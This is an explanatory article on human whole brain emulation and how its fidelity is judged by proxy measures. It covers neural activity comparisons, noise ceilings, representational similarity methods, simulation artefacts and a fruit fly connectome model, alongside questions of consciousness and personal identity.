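# Proxy measures for the fidelity of human brain emulations, and whether they are valid

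## What is a brain emulation, and why is its fidelity judged by proxies?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's behaviour by reproducing, at some chosen level of detail, how the brain's state at one moment leads to its state at the next. The usual plan is to scan a brain finely enough to recover its structure, build a software model from the scan, and run the model. Popular writing calls this "uploading". Nobody has done it for a human. Researchers still use definitions from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

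Fidelity is how closely an emulation matches the particular brain or person it copies. Researchers can measure some aspects of this match, for example by comparing the emulation's electrical activity with the brain's, or by asking the emulation and the person the same questions. They cannot measure others, most importantly whether the emulated person has any experiences. For those, they have to rely on proxies, which are quantities they can measure and hope will track what they can't.

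### Emulation and simulation

For Sandberg and Bostrom, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the inner workings that produce them. They define both terms formally for a system whose state at time t is x(t). A rule f turns the current state and the current input I into the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second function reads an output off the state, O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system, with rule F, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Software can qualify only because this relabelling is allowed. A voltage in a living cell can become a number in a computer's memory, as long as the number changes by the rule that governed the voltage.

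No model of a brain could meet this standard if it were taken literally. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, so two systems that start out almost identical can end up doing quite different things. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest the weaker requirement that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that the emulation does something the original might have done.

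*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction, using the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the brain that wrote it. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that it had none.

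### What the models contain and how researchers record a brain

A neuron is a cell that receives signals and passes them on. Its main output is the spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels along the cell's fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage. A human brain has an estimated 86 billion neurons and 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses. The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses.

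Many large brain models use a very simple stand-in for the neuron, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. It has one main variable, the voltage V across the cell's membrane, which follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

where I is the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance and V_rest the voltage at which the cell settles when nothing arrives. Input pushes V up, and the first term on the right drains it back towards rest at a speed that τ determines; this is the leak. When V reaches a threshold the unit emits a spike and V drops to a reset value. The shape of the cell, its many kinds of ion channel and nearly all of its chemistry drop out of the picture. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track the channels in each.

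Researchers have several ways to record activity in a living brain, and each has limits. In calcium imaging, they give neurons a fluorescent indicator that brightens when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the cell spikes, and film the neurons through a microscope. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the method can record about a million neurons at once in the mouse cortex, but it typically takes 1 to 30 frames a second and so misses many individual spikes. It also requires genetic engineering, so it can't currently be used in people. Electrodes inside the brain detect single spikes, and surgeons have recorded up to about 100 human neurons at a time with one probe.

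The methods that need no surgery are much coarser. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It samples hundreds of times a second or more, but each signal blends the activity of millions of neurons, mostly near the brain's surface. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain and measures blood oxygen, which rises after neurons have been active. One cubic millimetre of an fMRI image combines the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, and the blood response takes around ten seconds to rise and fall, so more than twenty spoken words can influence a single image.

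### Levels of detail

What the definition requires depends heavily on the chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala proposed at the workshop, and for most of them give order-of-magnitude estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time.

| Level | What the model represents | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
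| 1. Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI | no estimate |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them | no estimate |
| 3. Analog network population | Groups of neurons, with activity averaged over time | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Single neurons, their spikes and the state of their synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in parts of each cell | 10²² |
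| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene expression | 10²⁶ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Also how proteins have assembled | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they sit | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | Molecule positions and random molecular behaviour | 10⁴³ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | no estimate |

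Which level of detail suffices depends on what physicists call scale separation, where a system's large-scale behaviour can be predicted without its small-scale detail. One can follow the logic of a computer chip by tracking bits and ignoring individual electrons, but predicting a turbulent fluid's large-scale behaviour requires computing the small scale too. Emulation needs the brain to have a scale, somewhere above the atom, below which detail can be ignored. If there is none, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible.

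In an informal poll, most people at the workshop placed the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. Fiala thought that level 4 was the coarsest level that could capture what is specific to an individual's brain, and that a full account would probably need level 6 or finer. These are the opinions of a small group, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details a faithful emulation needs as an unresolved question.

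### What would count as success

The roadmap also sets out levels of success. The lowest levels are data rather than emulations: a parts list of the brain's components (1a), a complete scan (1b) and a database that combines the two (2). A functional brain emulation (3) shows basic kinds of brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep. A species-generic emulation (4) has the full range of human behaviour and can learn, but doesn't reproduce a particular person. An individual brain emulation (5) retains most of one person's memories and skills, and its activity is more like that of the person's brain than that of any other brain. An emulation could meet this last condition and still be a poor likeness of the person, since it only has to resemble them more than it resembles anyone else.

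The top level has three criteria. A social role-fit emulation (6a) can fill a human role, and in the limiting case people who know the original cannot tell its replies from hers. A mind emulation (6b) has the same kind of conscious experience as the original brain would have had. A personal identity emulation (6c) is correctly described as a continuation of the original person, either literally the same person or a surviving continuer of her.

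Sandberg and Bostrom set these three aside as poorly understood and hard to turn into tests, and say it is not obvious whether success at levels 4 and 5 would also achieve them. Setting them aside made sense for engineers planning scanners and computers, but it leaves open most of what a person considering the procedure would want to know.

### How far off a human emulation is

No laboratory has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, the minimum for what Zanichelli and colleagues call a "whole brain". The closest recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Complete connectomes exist for the worm and the fruit fly. For humans, the largest volume imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007 percent of a brain, and its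 first release contained 104 fully checked neurons out of some 16,000 cells. A team at Fudan University has run a simulation with 86 billion model neurons and fitted it to fMRI data, but it resembles a human brain only in size. According to *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by the report's project lead, the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, five to ten times too few, and ran the model at roughly 1/120 of real speed. The essay lists what any viable emulation must include (the wiring, some non-neuronal cells and hormones, accurate activity, and wiring that changes with use) and concludes that no existing model has all of it. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, estimated that a human emulation was "likely a few decades away" and that emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish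 were three to eight years away. One of its investigators co-wrote the 2025 report, so the two sources' forecasts are not independent.

### Three copies of one woman

No human brain emulation exists, so the example here is imaginary. Suppose researchers record a woman's brain activity and behaviour at length, in far more detail than anyone can today, and also make a complete scan of her brain. They use the recordings and the scan to build three candidate copies.

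- **Copy A** simulates her brain neuron by neuron on an ordinary digital computer. Every neuron and synapse in the scan has a counterpart in the software, and the counterparts follow the same rules of change. The processor underneath looks nothing like a brain.
- **Copy B** is an artificial network that the researchers trained until it reproduced her recordings. None of its parts corresponds to any particular part of her anatomy.
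- **Copy C** is a purpose-built piece of hardware whose physical connections follow her connectome. It runs the same dynamics as A, and for the same input it gives the same output.

By the definitions above, A and C are emulations at the level of neurons and synapses. B is a simulation, like the language model that learns from a diary, although B has much richer data to learn from.

### Three things a copy might preserve

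A proxy for whether an emulation is a good copy could be meant to track any of at least three target properties. One is cognitive function, the copy's ability to perceive, remember, plan, talk and learn. It corresponds roughly to criteria 3, 4 and 6a, and tests can measure it fairly directly.

Personal identity concerns whether the copy is her, which depends partly on physical detail. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that synapses missed during reconstruction could erase or distort memories, so that the emulated person would wake with a kind of amnesia. But no amount of matching detail settles criterion 6c, because A and C could match her equally well, and two things cannot both be numerically identical with one woman. Whether each could still count as her survivor depends on what survival consists in, which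 we have to answer by argument.

Consciousness, criterion 6b, is whether there is anything it is like to be the copy. The natural way to find out would be to ask, which is how we usually find out what other people are feeling. The trouble is that an answer is a piece of behaviour. When somebody asks the woman whether she is conscious, a chain of events in her brain ends in her saying yes. A functionally faithful copy, by definition, goes through a corresponding chain and also says yes. It does so if it has experiences, and it does so if it has none. In terms of probability,

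odds after asking = odds before asking × P(yes | conscious) / P(yes | not conscious)

and for a copy of this kind both probabilities are close to 1. The ratio is therefore close to 1 as well, and the answer leaves the odds where they were. Copy B is no better off, since her own claims to be conscious are among the recordings it learned to reproduce.

A functionalist, who holds that having a mind depends on a system's functional organisation and not on its material, will reply that a faithful copy without experience is impossible. If so, the copy is conscious, but that conclusion rests on the theory and the evidence of the copy's functional fidelity, to which its "yes" adds only one more item. Another reply is that consciousness might influence behaviour in some way that no computer can reproduce. In that case an unconscious copy would sooner or later behave wrongly, and functional tests would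 detect the error. Sandberg and Bostrom assume instead that either brain activity is computable or whatever is uncomputable in it makes no functional difference to behaviour. On that assumption, testing behaviour cannot reveal a missing mind. Enough apparent success with emulation would then be good evidence that different physical systems can have the same abilities, but it is hard to accept their remark that it would be persuasive evidence that such systems can have the same mental states.

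### Proxies and how they go wrong

Validity is the extent to which a measure tracks the property it is used to judge. It differs from reliability, which Linssen and Koene define as consistency of results across occasions, testers and versions of a test. A bathroom scale that gives the same reading every morning may be reliable, but it is not a valid measure of intelligence. A measure can also be valid for one property but not another. For example, a memory test may be a good guide to whether a copy can remember but useless for judging whether it feels anything.

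A high test score also doesn't always indicate fidelity. If the original person had dyslexia, Linssen and Koene expect the emulation to have it too, so a copy that read fluently would fail. They propose a broad battery of tests, from spike statistics to card sorting, but regard passing it as necessary but not sufficient for fidelity.

A proxy can err in two directions. It gives a false positive when it indicates a target property that is absent. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* describes what looks like a real case. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked, groomed and fed, and many viewers took it for an uploaded insect. By the foundation's account, the walking and grooming were already programmed into the simulated body and the brain model only switched them on, so almost any signal would have produced something that looked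 like a fly. Linssen and Koene both work at the foundation, which favours emulation research, so this criticism comes from inside the field. Copy B could mislead in the same way, because it could match every recording of the woman and still respond wrongly to the first new situation it met.

A false negative occurs when the property is present but the proxy indicates that it is absent. Comparing A with the woman spike by spike over an hour would probably produce a false negative, because chaos would make their spikes diverge even if A were as good a copy as physics allows.

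A false positive or a false negative about consciousness could seriously harm someone. Current scanning methods destroy the brain, so a person who trusted a false positive might give up her life to create an emulation that has no experiences. After a false negative, an operator might pause, edit or delete an emulation that can suffer.

The three copies also show that the proxies cannot all be right. Any measure based only on activity or behaviour must give the same result for A and C, because the two do the same things, but a measure based on physical wiring may give different results. If A and C differ in consciousness, the measures based on activity or behaviour are wrong about one of them. If they do not differ, any measure that gives different results for them is wrong about one of them.

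## How is neural activity compared between a brain and its emulation?

Copy A would fail a spike-by-spike comparison with the woman however good it was, and so would the woman herself if researchers compared her brain's responses to the same piece of music on two consecutive days.

Part of the reason is that when a spike arrives at a synapse, the synapse often releases no transmitter, so nothing reaches the next neuron. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) gives a release probability for one kind of connection in the rat cortex of about 50 percent in tissue slices and an estimated 10 percent in the living animal.

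The network then amplifies these small differences. Nolte and colleagues showed this in a detailed simulation of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the simulation's whole state and restarted it twice, changing only the random numbers that govern events such as transmitter release. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as in two unrelated runs. When they removed the randomness and injected a single extra spike into one neuron, the activity still diverged, but more slowly. When they fed each neuron a fixed recording of its inputs, so that a disturbance could not spread, the extra spike had only a small, brief effect.

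Tiny differences also grow when the same model runs on two simulators. According to *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations*, differences in rounding or random numbers often mean that researchers can compare the results only statistically.

Spike timing may still matter even though spike trains are variable. In the simulated rat cortex, signals from the thalamus, which relays sensory input, briefly overcame the chaos and made neurons spike reliably to the millisecond. *Philosophy of the Spike* calls it a category error to infer from variable spike trains that the brain can only use average rates, because a theory based on rates states that the variability exists but doesn't explain it. Some of the variability may also come from unmeasured causes. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* cites work on alert monkeys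 in which reducing the tiny eye movements made during fixation made spike counts in the visual cortex less variable.

A fairer standard is that the emulation's activity should differ from the brain's by no more than the brain's own activity varies between repeated recordings under the same conditions. This makes Sandberg and Bostrom's requirement about noise measurable. To apply it, researchers need to record the brain repeatedly and decide which statistics should match.

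### Spikes, rates and correlations

The most fine-grained measures compare two spike trains, the lists of times at which a neuron fired. The Victor–Purpura distance is the smallest total penalty for turning one train into the other, where adding or deleting a spike adds 1 and moving a spike by Δt adds q·|Δt|. With q = 0.1 per millisecond, a spike that comes 5 milliseconds late adds 0.5 to the distance. A spike that comes more than 20 milliseconds late adds 2, because deleting it and inserting another gives a smaller penalty than moving it. The researcher chooses q, which sets how much timing matters. At q = 0, only the number of spikes counts.

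Comparing spike times makes most sense for a single cell with a known input. *Bridging Hierarchies in Multi-Scale Models of Neural Systems* describes how researchers used a measure of spike synchrony to check how much simplified synapses changed the output of one simulated rat hippocampal cell. In a whole network, chaos makes spike-train distances large even between two good copies. These distances also treat each neuron separately, so they leave out how neurons fire together.

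Coarser statistics drop the exact times. A neuron's firing rate is its number of spikes divided by the length of the recording. Two neurons can have the same rate although one fires like a metronome and the other in bursts, so researchers also look at the intervals between spikes. If I₁, I₂, … Iₙ are successive intervals, a common index of irregularity is the local variation,

LV = 3/(n − 1) × Σ (Iᵢ − Iᵢ₊₁)² / (Iᵢ + Iᵢ₊₁)²

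which is 0 for a perfectly regular neuron and averages 1 for one that fires at random moments with a constant rate.

*Reproducible Neural Network Simulations* (Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of why one statistic is not enough. It compares a network of 1,000 model neurons running on an ordinary computer with the same network on SpiNNaker, a machine built for spiking networks. It measures the difference between two distributions by effect size, which is the difference between their means divided by the pooled standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. At one stage the effect size was below 0.08 for firing rates and for correlations between neurons, but 1.28 for local variation, a measure of how irregularly neurons fire. The SpiNNaker neurons fired at about the right rate but much too regularly, because of a fault in how the program detected that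 a neuron had reached its threshold. Correcting the fault lowered the effect size for local variation to 0.28 but raised the effect size for firing rates to 0.41.

Neither rates nor intervals contain any information about coordination. For that, researchers count each neuron's spikes in successive time bins and correlate the counts of every pair:

ρ = ⟨(x − μₓ)(y − μᵧ)⟩ / (σₓ σᵧ)

Here x and y are the two neurons' counts, μ and σ are their means and standard deviations, and the angle brackets denote an average over bins. With 2-millisecond bins, ρ reflects nearly simultaneous spikes, and with 100-millisecond bins, it reflects slower rises and falls in activity. Because ρ is calculated for pairs of neurons, it does not capture patterns that exist only among three or more.

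The pairwise correlations form a matrix C, which researchers can summarise by its eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which Cv = λv has a nonzero solution v. A large eigenvalue means that a group of neurons rises and falls together and accounts for much of the network's variation. The eigenvalues don't identify which neurons are in the group. If every neuron in the woman's brain traded its activity with another neuron, the eigenvalues would stay the same, so they are a poor guide to whether an emulation is a copy of her brain in particular.

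They can also agree for trivial reasons. Gutzen and colleagues report an effect size of practically zero for the eigenvalues of their two networks. This result was guaranteed, because the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always sum to the number of neurons, so their mean is always 1. But the largest eigenvalue was considerably higher on SpiNNaker.

A comparison that does keep track of individual neurons puts the pairwise correlations of each network in a list, in the same order, and computes

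|c₁ · c₂| / (‖c₁‖ ‖c₂‖)

which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. The two networks scored between 0.18 and 0.21. When the team shuffled the neurons' labels, the average score fell to around 0.1, so the match was far better than chance. It is still a low number for two versions of one network with the same wiring and the same input. To know whether 0.2 is good, one would need to know how well two slightly disturbed runs of the original program match each other.

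### Predicted activity and the noise ceiling

In much of the research on brain models, researchers show an animal or a person a set of images or sounds, have the model predict each neuron's response, and score the model by how well its predictions correlate with the recordings. The images and sounds must not have been used to fit the model, or the score won't show whether it can predict new responses.

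A raw correlation between predicted and recorded activity is hard to interpret, because a score of 0.5 might come from an excellent model of a noisy neuron or a poor model of a reliable one (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016, *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*). Researchers therefore estimate the noise ceiling, the highest score a model could reach given the noise.

The usual derivation treats each recorded response as a repeatable signal plus noise that is independent from trial to trial. If the signal has variance S and the noise variance N, the expected correlation between two trials is the reliability

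r = S / (S + N)

A perfect model predicts the signal and none of the noise. Its correlation with a single trial is

S / √(S × (S + N)) = √r

*Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* explains that the square root appears because a comparison between two noisy trials includes noise from both, while a comparison between a noise-free model and one trial includes noise only from that trial.

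Suppose repeated responses correlate at 0.64. The ceiling on a model's correlation with single trials is then √0.64 = 0.8, so a model that correlates at 0.6 reaches 0.6/0.8, or 75 percent, of the ceiling. The same model explains 0.36 of a possible 0.64 of the variance, or 56 percent. Both figures are correct, so a reader has to check which one a paper reports. Using the reliability itself, 0.64, as the ceiling for the correlation is a mistake, and would make the model appear to reach 0.6/0.64, or 94 percent. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work showing that this mistake is common and can inflate scores.

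The ceiling also depends on how the experimenters treat their data. Averaging n trials divides the noise variance by n, so the ceiling becomes

√( S / (S + N/n) )

Averaging ten trials from the same neuron raises the ceiling from 0.8 to about 0.97. Scores against averaged responses can therefore be compared with scores against single trials only after each is divided by its own ceiling. The result is the normalised correlation that Schoppe and colleagues recommend, and *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) applies it to individual neurons. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* derives a ceiling of the same form for brain scans.

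The ceiling is harder to estimate than the formula suggests. Maier and colleagues analysed four common estimators and found that existing methods put the ceiling too low in different settings. A ceiling that is too low makes every model look better than it is. One of the estimators treats all variation across trials as noise, even when the repeatable part of a person's response grows or shrinks because her attention drifts.

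An emulation raises a further complication, because it would presumably be noisy itself. When both sides are noisy the ceiling is approximately

√(r_brain × r_model)

a formula that *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses for people's ratings of images and a network's predictions of them. If the woman's neurons and copy A's both have a reliability of 0.64, a perfect copy would correlate with her at only 0.64 on single trials, exactly as well as she correlates with herself. A copy that scored much higher on single trials would be suspicious.

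The ceiling applies to a model that receives only the stimulus. An emulation that also started from the brain's actual state might exceed it for a short time, since it could predict some of what the formula counts as noise. In the simulated rat cortex, runs that shared a starting state remained measurably more similar to each other than unrelated runs were for up to about 400 milliseconds.

Correlation doesn't measure the average firing rate or the size of the fluctuations. A model could predict 100 spikes a second for a neuron that fires at 10 and still get a perfect score, if its predictions rose and fell in step with the neuron's firing. An alternative measure, signal power explained, penalises fluctuations of the wrong size, but it has no lower limit. Schoppe and colleagues show a noisy prediction that clearly follows some of the neuron's main peaks but scores −39 percent, while a model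 neuron that never fires scores 0.

### The geometry of responses

The comparisons between particular neurons described so far all assume that each neuron in the brain has a known counterpart in the model. Copy B has no such counterparts, and neither do most of the artificial networks that researchers compare with brains. In these cases, researchers can use linear predictivity, in which they find the weighted combination of the model's units that best predicts each recorded neuron's activity. They can also compare the pattern of similarities among the brain's responses with the pattern among the model's.

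Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether stimuli that evoke similar responses in the brain also evoke similar responses in the model. For every pair of stimuli, researchers calculate how differently a population of neurons responds to them, usually as 1 minus the correlation between the two response patterns. With 100 images, this gives a 100-by-100 table of dissimilarities. They make the same table for the model and correlate the two tables. If the brain responds similarly to cats and dogs but differently to houses, a model with the same pattern of similarities will score well, even if its individual units don't match individual neurons.

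Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works from the responses themselves. Let X be a matrix of the brain's responses with a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron, let Y be the same for the model, and subtract from every column its mean. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / ( ‖XᵀX‖_F × ‖YᵀY‖_F )

where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams notes that RSA and CKA become formally equivalent once one adds a centring step to RSA, although researchers routinely treat them as separate tools.

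*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) explains that rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the responses does not change linear CKA. The measure can therefore miss large differences in how individual neurons respond. Suppose two stimuli drive a brain's two neurons to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) relative to their average, so only the first neuron distinguishes the stimuli. In a model, the same stimuli produce (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71), so both neurons distinguish them equally well. The linear CKA between the brain and the model is still 1, a perfect score.

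This tolerance is useful for comparing a brain with an artificial network, but for an emulation it ignores the correspondence between each neuron and its copy, which the researchers worked hard to obtain. A high CKA between the woman and copy A would be a much weaker result than a good neuron-by-neuron match.

Wu and colleagues tested how well similarity measures recover known structure. They compared 35 vision networks, treating those with the same design and training as a family, and checked whether each measure gave higher similarity within families than between them. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) separated the families best, with average within-family and between-family similarity 3.95 standard deviations apart. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) was close behind at 3.91. Linear predictivity, which allows the most flexible mapping, separated them less well. The pattern was similar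 in fMRI data from four people, where a good measure was expected to distinguish different visual areas and give high similarity for the same area across people.

That last criterion is wrong for an emulation of a particular person. To show that a copy is the woman's, a measure has to detect how her visual cortex differs from everyone else's. Success at finding what people share is not evidence that a measure can detect those differences.

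Williams counts well over 30 similarity measures in the literature and recommends that neuroscientists report several. He also warns against confusing prediction with similarity. A model's activity may predict the brain's very well while the brain's activity predicts the model's badly, for example if the model contains much that the brain does not. RSA and CKA, by contrast, give the same number in both directions.

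### Dynamics and disturbances

RSA and CKA also don't measure the order in which neural states occur. If researchers recorded a brain and a model at 1,000 moments and shuffled both recordings in the same way, neither score would change. But emulation is defined by how each state leads to the next.

Dynamical similarity analysis compares exactly that. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) uses it on small artificial networks. The first step is to find, for each system, the matrix A that best maps its activity at one moment to its activity at the next. The distance between systems X and Y is then

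d = min over C of ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖_F

where C ranges over all rotations and reflections. Trying out every C removes differences that come only from how the activity is spread over neurons. In the simplest case each system has one unit and C makes no difference. If a disturbance shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step in one system and to 0.5 in the other, the distance is 0.4, however similar the values that the two units take.

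*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) presents a faster version of the method. In tests on simulated systems and artificial networks, it distinguished between systems whose states had similar geometry but different dynamics, and identified shared dynamics in systems built differently. The tests did not include brain emulations. Like CKA, the method ignores which neuron does what. It also describes the dynamics with a linear map, which can only approximate a network whose neurons have thresholds.

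All the measures above can be computed from passive recordings, which cover only the states the brain happened to visit. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other or a third may be driving both, and the recordings could look the same either way. Stimulating one neuron and recording the other would help distinguish these cases. To compare an emulation with a brain this way, researchers can deliver the same pulse to both many times, average each system's response, and subtract its average activity without a pulse. The difference is the pulse's effect, which they can correlate across the two systems like any other response.

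Comparing responses to stimulation comes closer than the other measures to testing whether the brain and its emulation follow the same rule. It leaves out any sites and states that the experimenters did not try, and averaging hides the variability between repeats. Because current scanning methods destroy the brain, the experimenters would have to record the person's responses before the scan. Clinicians already use a coarse version in patients, delivering a magnetic pulse through the skull and scoring the complexity of the EEG response.

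The speed at which a disturbance grows could also serve as a statistic. In the simulated rat cortex, the similarity of voltages between two runs decayed with a time constant of about 23 milliseconds. But nobody can restart a living brain from a saved state, so this comparison works only between two models.

### Errors from the computer

A digital computer calculates the network's state in discrete time steps because it cannot follow a differential equation continuously. Linssen and Koene note that halving the time step typically doubles the computation, so modelers are always tempted to make it large.

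In *Reproducing Polychronization* (2018), Pauli, Weidel and colleagues studied the effects of this in the 1,000-neuron network that Gutzen's team also used. Eugene Izhikevich had published the network to demonstrate "polychronous groups", sets of neurons that fire in a fixed sequence. His program used a time step of 1 millisecond, ten times longer than usual, and its neurons frequently reached about 1,000 millivolts, a voltage no living neuron reaches. The team built a second version that calculated voltages every 0.1 milliseconds but allowed spikes only on whole milliseconds, and a third that used 0.1-millisecond steps throughout.

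| | Original, 1 ms | Fine voltages, spikes on 1 ms grid | 0.1 ms throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate (spikes per second) | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.84 |
| Irregularity of intervals (coefficient of variation) | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Synchrony, 1 ms bins (Fano factor) | 2.21 | 2.29 | 1.89 |
| Synchrony, 0.5 ms bins (Fano factor) | 12.20 | 12.34 | 2.91 |
| Strongest rhythm | about 40 Hz | about 27 Hz | about 25 Hz |
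| Polychronous groups found | 4,300 | 13,000 | 151 |

The Fano factor is the variance of the population's spike count per bin divided by its mean, and it rises when neurons fire together. Firing rates and irregularity barely differ between the last two versions, but the number of groups falls from 13,000 to 151. Forcing spikes onto a time grid had made neurons that fired at slightly different times appear to fire at once, and this artificial synchrony produced most of the groups. The 40 Hz rhythm, which lies in a range neuroscientists study closely, was an artefact of the coarse voltage calculation.

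The table also shows that the choice of bin width can hide the problem. The synchrony looks similar in all three versions with 1-millisecond bins, but the grid becomes visible with half-millisecond bins because every second bin has to be empty. The number of groups also depends on the analysis. Izhikevich's program accepted a group only if its longest chain had at least seven layers. Lowering that minimum to five raised the count in the original model from 4,305 to 27,116, and raising it to ten cut the count to 608.

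Numerical choices can therefore produce a false match. If researchers ran a reference model and a candidate emulation on the same 1-millisecond grid, both would show the artificial synchrony, so they would appear to agree very closely. *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations* (Trensch, Gutzen et al., 2018) makes the general point that using the same incorrect methods will accurately reproduce an incorrect result.

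A comparison can also find a false mismatch. *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers* compares the distribution of spike intervals for one network on four simulators. Auryn and Brian, which used less precise integration, each gave consistent results from run to run, but their distributions differed from those of the other two by more than repeated runs differ from each other. A sound model of a brain could fail a strict test for the same reason. Number formats can also cause errors. At one stage of the SpiNNaker work, after plots of the two networks' spikes had come to look much alike, Gutzen and colleagues found eight neurons that occasionally fired 1,000 times a second for several hundred milliseconds because a variable had overflowed.

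The standard precaution is to repeat the simulation with a smaller time step and see whether the statistics change. This takes a lot of computation for a whole brain, and testing a small piece first may not help. *Time step sensitivity in large scale compartmental models of the neocortex* (Crone, Boothe and colleagues, 2018) found that step sizes chosen by trial on small networks transferred poorly to larger ones.

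### The Brain Emulation Challenge

The methods above compare activity. It is harder to check whether a team has also recovered the right circuit from a scan, because researchers don't completely know the structure and function of any brain. The Carboncopies Foundation's *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, presented at a neuroscience conference in 2025, tries to avoid this problem by using artificial tissue.

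The organisers use a simulator of neuronal growth to generate a virtual piece of brain that contains a circuit with a known function. They then produce the kind of data a laboratory would collect from it, such as simulated electron microscope images. Entrants try to reconstruct a working circuit from these data, and the organisers can compare the result with the original. The data sets come in levels of increasing difficulty, each with a list of its simplifications. This approach is modelled on computer vision, where researchers compare their methods on shared sets of labelled images.

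The foundation plans to score both structure and function. For structure, its software division, BrainGenix, lists edit distance (the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the reconstructed network into the true one) and measures of whether synapses and types of neuron are in the right places. For function, it lists the correlation of firing patterns with the original's, the complexity of the dynamics under various stimuli, and the prediction of behaviour. BrainGenix describes these as goals that may not yet be fully implemented.

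A reconstruction's structural and functional scores can disagree. If it misses one synapse, its edit distance is 1 whether that synapse was redundant or carried the circuit's only output. Synthetic tissue helps researchers find out which structural errors affect function, because they can rerun the true circuit as often as they like, from the same starting state and with any disturbance.

A good score on virtual tissue would be evidence about the reconstruction method and only indirectly about brains. The tissue contains only the mechanisms its designers put in. If real neurons depend on something the designers left out, a method could recover every synthetic circuit perfectly and still fail on real cortex.

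## How closely do existing brain models match real brains?

Real neurons have mechanisms that modellers leave out. Researchers can best see how much this matters in the adult fruit fly, because they have its complete connectome and can switch single types of its neurons on and off. Models of larger brains cover one region or are much coarser. The field also has no standard evaluation criteria, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, so a percentage for a fly model can't be ranked against a correlation for a mouse model.

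### A fly brain with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, one for each neuron that proofreaders had checked in an adult fly's brain. All the model neurons have the same threshold, time constant and delay, and differ only in their wiring. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

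w = ± (number of synapses from j to i) × 0.275 mV

with a plus sign if j's predicted transmitter excites other neurons and a minus sign if it inhibits them. The team took the other physical constants from earlier work, which left the 0.275 mV as the only free parameter. They chose it so that driving the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80 percent of its maximum. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the tube a fly feeds with.

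That calibration used the strength of MN9's response to sugar, so that result can't also test the model, but adjusting a single number leaves little room to fit the other results. The model's accuracy also depends little on the number's exact value. When the team raised or lowered it by 30 percent and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell from 91 percent to 88 and 85 percent. The assumption that the transmitter glutamate always inhibits is shakier. When the team made it excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

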